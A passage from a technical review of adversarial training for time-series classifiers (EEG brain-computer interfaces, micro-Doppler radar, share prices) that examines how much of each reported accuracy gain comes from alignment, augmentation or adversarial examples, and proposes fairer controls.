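Accuracy rose by 12.5 percentage points from the first figure to the last, but alignment alone accounts for 9.0 of those points and adversarial training for at most 3.5. Even 3.5 is optimistic, because 73.28% is the best test result across several perturbation budgets. A budget chosen on separate validation data might have given a smaller gain.

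Adversarial training lowered accuracy by nearly five points before alignment but raised it afterwards. Wu attributes the usual loss to adversarial examples polluting the training data, but this does not explain why alignment should reverse it. One plausible reason is that a single ε suits everyone only if their signals have similar strengths. If one person's EEG is five times as strong as another's, an ε that barely affects the first could wipe out the information in the second. Scaling ε to each person's signal strength without aligning the channels would test this.

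Another possibility is that a compact network may not have enough capacity both to fit unaligned data, in which the same class looks different from person to person, and to resist adversarial examples. Similarly, when Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a small digit classifier, it failed to learn to separate the classes.

*SAFE*, a method published in January 2026 for training EEG classifiers without pooling people's recordings, cites ABAT as improving accuracy on both clean and attacked trials. The citation describes the earlier result without replicating it.

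### Adding augmentation

*Data alignment based adversarial defense benchmark for EEG-based BCIs* (Chen, Jia and Wu, 2025) found, according to Wu, that adding data augmentation to alignment and adversarial training further improved accuracy and robustness.

PAT uses the same three steps and also draws on recordings from other people. Each person in turn is the target user, for whom the method has a small set of labelled trials. It aligns these trials, adds a copy of each with its amplitude raised or lowered by 5%, and trains on PGD examples of both. Information from the other people comes in one of three forms that protect their privacy:

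- a network trained on their pooled recordings
- a network trained by federated learning, in which the recordings stay with each person and only weights are shared
- the recordings themselves, with added noise that hides each person's identity

The table compares PAT with ordinary training on the same data. Every experiment used alignment, so alignment cannot account for the differences. The first column averages results over three motor-imagery datasets, and the others show results for seizure detection and emotion recognition.

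| Information from other people | Motor imagery | Seizures (NICU) | Emotions (SEED) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network from pooled recordings | 66.3% → 69.8% | 85.0% → 86.8% | 61.0% → 62.0% |
| Network from federated learning | 67.0% → 70.2% | 80.9% → 88.4% | 61.5% → 62.0% |
| Disguised recordings | 69.0% → 71.0% | 83.9% → 87.3% | 62.2% → 61.2% |

Clean accuracy rose in eight of the nine comparisons and fell only on SEED with disguised recordings. These are averages over five repetitions and many people, so the overall pattern is more convincing than the gain on any one dataset.

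Perturbation budgets explain little of the difference in accuracy. Chen and colleagues took their budgets from the ABAT study, using ε = 0.01 for SEED, because emotional responses are weaker, and 0.03 for every other dataset. On the seizure data they also tried budgets from 0.01 to 0.05, and all of them gave higher clean accuracy than ordinary training.

The table still combines the effect of adversarial training with that of augmentation. The researchers removed each step in turn and reported that alignment, augmentation and adversarial training each substantially improved accuracy on clean trials, although augmentation helped less when the disguised recordings were available.

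Networks trained only on the target user's trials give a cleaner comparison. On Weibo2014, a dataset with six kinds of imagined movement, EEGNet scored 38.6% with ordinary training and 47.7% with adversarial training, both on aligned data without augmentation. This nine-point gain is the largest in these studies that adversarial training alone could explain. Each person's training set had only 96 to 288 trials, with 64 channels each, and a regulariser should help most when there is so little data.

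The ordinary network was also a weak baseline. A classical method, spatial filters followed by a linear classifier, scored 40.9% on the same data. With so few trials, EEGNet was evidently overfitting or undertrained, and other remedies might have worked too. RSE, a defence that adds random noise inside the network, did not. It scored 27.1%, although a lower noise level might have done better.

The contribution of augmentation is harder to believe. Averaged over the three motor-imagery datasets, PAT was 5.1 points more accurate on clean trials than aligned adversarial training when both used only the target user's data. Adding a copy of each trial scaled up or down by 5% provides almost no new information, but it doubles the training set and therefore the number of weight updates per epoch. Training on two identical copies of each trial would show whether the extra updates were responsible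 for the gain.

The budget of ε = 0.03 is hard to compare with the usual 0.1 on the UCR archive because the scale of the aligned data is unclear. The published formula for R does not divide by the number of time steps, 512, so it would give each aligned channel a standard deviation of about 0.04, and the budget would be two thirds of that. But in the researchers' plot, a trial attacked with ε = 0.01 almost coincides with the original. They probably did divide by 512, which would make the standard deviation about 1 and the budget less than a third of the UCR one.

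Alignment does not create impossible inputs, unlike the z-normalisation in the CERN classifier. Chen and colleagues computed R from the target user's training trials and kept it fixed for the test, so every change to an aligned trial corresponds to some change in the voltages. But the two changes differ in size. In the two-channel example, raising both aligned channels by 0.01 requires raising both voltages by 0.03.

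How batch normalisation is computed can affect accuracy under attack more than adversarial training does. In the federated setting, the network computed its means and standard deviations from each test batch instead of using stored averages. An ordinarily trained network then classified 54.1% of attacked SEED trials correctly, compared with 26.7% in the pooled setting. Adversarial training with PAT raised the pooled figure only to 38.2%. The higher federated accuracy doesn't prove robustness, because the changing statistics may have made the attack less effective, and the two settings also differ in how the ordinary network was trained.

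PAT's gains require longer training. On the seizure data, training took 4.8 seconds with the ordinary method, 17.8 seconds with one PGD step and 68.6 seconds with ten. Classifying a new trial takes no longer than it does after ordinary training.

### Radar and shifts in time

A walking person's torso, arms and legs move at different speeds, so they shift the frequency of a radar echo by different amounts. The pattern of these shifts over time is called a micro-Doppler signature. Classifiers usually receive it as an image of frequency against time.

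In *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification* (2022), Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues tested two convolutional networks on such data. Both were extremely vulnerable to adversarial examples and sensitive to small shifts in time, even though starting a recording slightly later does not change what the person is doing. The researchers attributed both weaknesses to overfitting, and found that training on adversarial examples together with time-shifted copies gave networks that generalised better.

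Adversarial examples within a typical perturbation budget do not include shifts in time, and training on time-shifted copies does not stop the network from relying on faint details that move with the signal. Using both therefore makes sense, but the combined result does not show how much adversarial training added. Because time-shifted copies take almost no computation to make, a fair test would first train with them alone and then measure what adversarial examples add.

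The networks were also naturally less vulnerable when their input was a cadence-velocity diagram, which shows how often each speed recurs instead of when it occurs. A Fourier transform along the time axis produces this diagram, and discarding the phase removes most of the effect of a time shift. Like alignment in EEG, this preprocessing removed an irrelevant difference that the network would otherwise have had to learn to ignore.

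### What the gains have in common

All of these data are noisy, which makes adversarial training more likely to improve accuracy. Next-day share prices are the noisiest, since even the best model was right only 57% of the time. But noise does not guarantee a gain. SEED, which has the weakest signals of the EEG datasets, needed a smaller ε, gained at most about one point and had the only loss. The useful differences between its classes may be nearly as small as the perturbations.

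Most of the tests also involved a shift between training and test data. The stock and volume models trained on one period and predicted a later one. PAT trained on the first part of a person's recordings and classified trials from the rest. Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical reason why this should matter. They bound the error on shifted test data by a term that grows with the model's sensitivity to perturbations. The ideal perturbation for each measurement is as large as that measurement's average shift. Most UCR datasets contain less shift of this kind.

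That argument applies only to shifts about as small as the perturbations. Differences between people's EEG are much larger, and adversarial training reduced accuracy unless alignment had first removed most of them. A study could check the role of shift by testing two networks, one trained adversarially and one not, on held-out data from the training period and from a later period. If adversarial training mainly prepares a model for shift, its advantage should be larger in the later period.

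Weak baselines explain part of the remaining pattern. The largest improvements were for an EEGNet that a classical method could beat and a linear volume model that did worse than a 20-day average. Gains were smaller where ordinary training already worked well. The pooled network for detecting seizures improved by less than two points, and the CERN classifier classified only one more window correctly after fine-tuning.

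These studies also differ from the UCR experiment in how they tuned adversarial training. Feng and colleagues fixed the other settings at the ordinary network's best values, then tried seven values of β and five of ε on validation data. This gave Adv-ALSTM up to 35 more configurations with which to improve on a baseline that was already tuned. Zhang and colleagues searched over the norm, the number of attack steps and ε, whereas the AdvProp experiment on the UCR archive may have used a single budget throughout. PAT's result is the most persuasive in this respect, because it improved accuracy with a budget that the researchers had mostly fixed in advance.

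None of these studies includes a well-tuned version of the random control that Miyato and colleagues used on images. The share-price study applied its random perturbation to a different part of the network from the adversarial one, and the EEG comparison tested only one noise-based defence at one setting. Training on random noise of the best size, added at the same point as the adversarial perturbation, would show whether improving a time-series classifier's accuracy requires adversarial perturbations.
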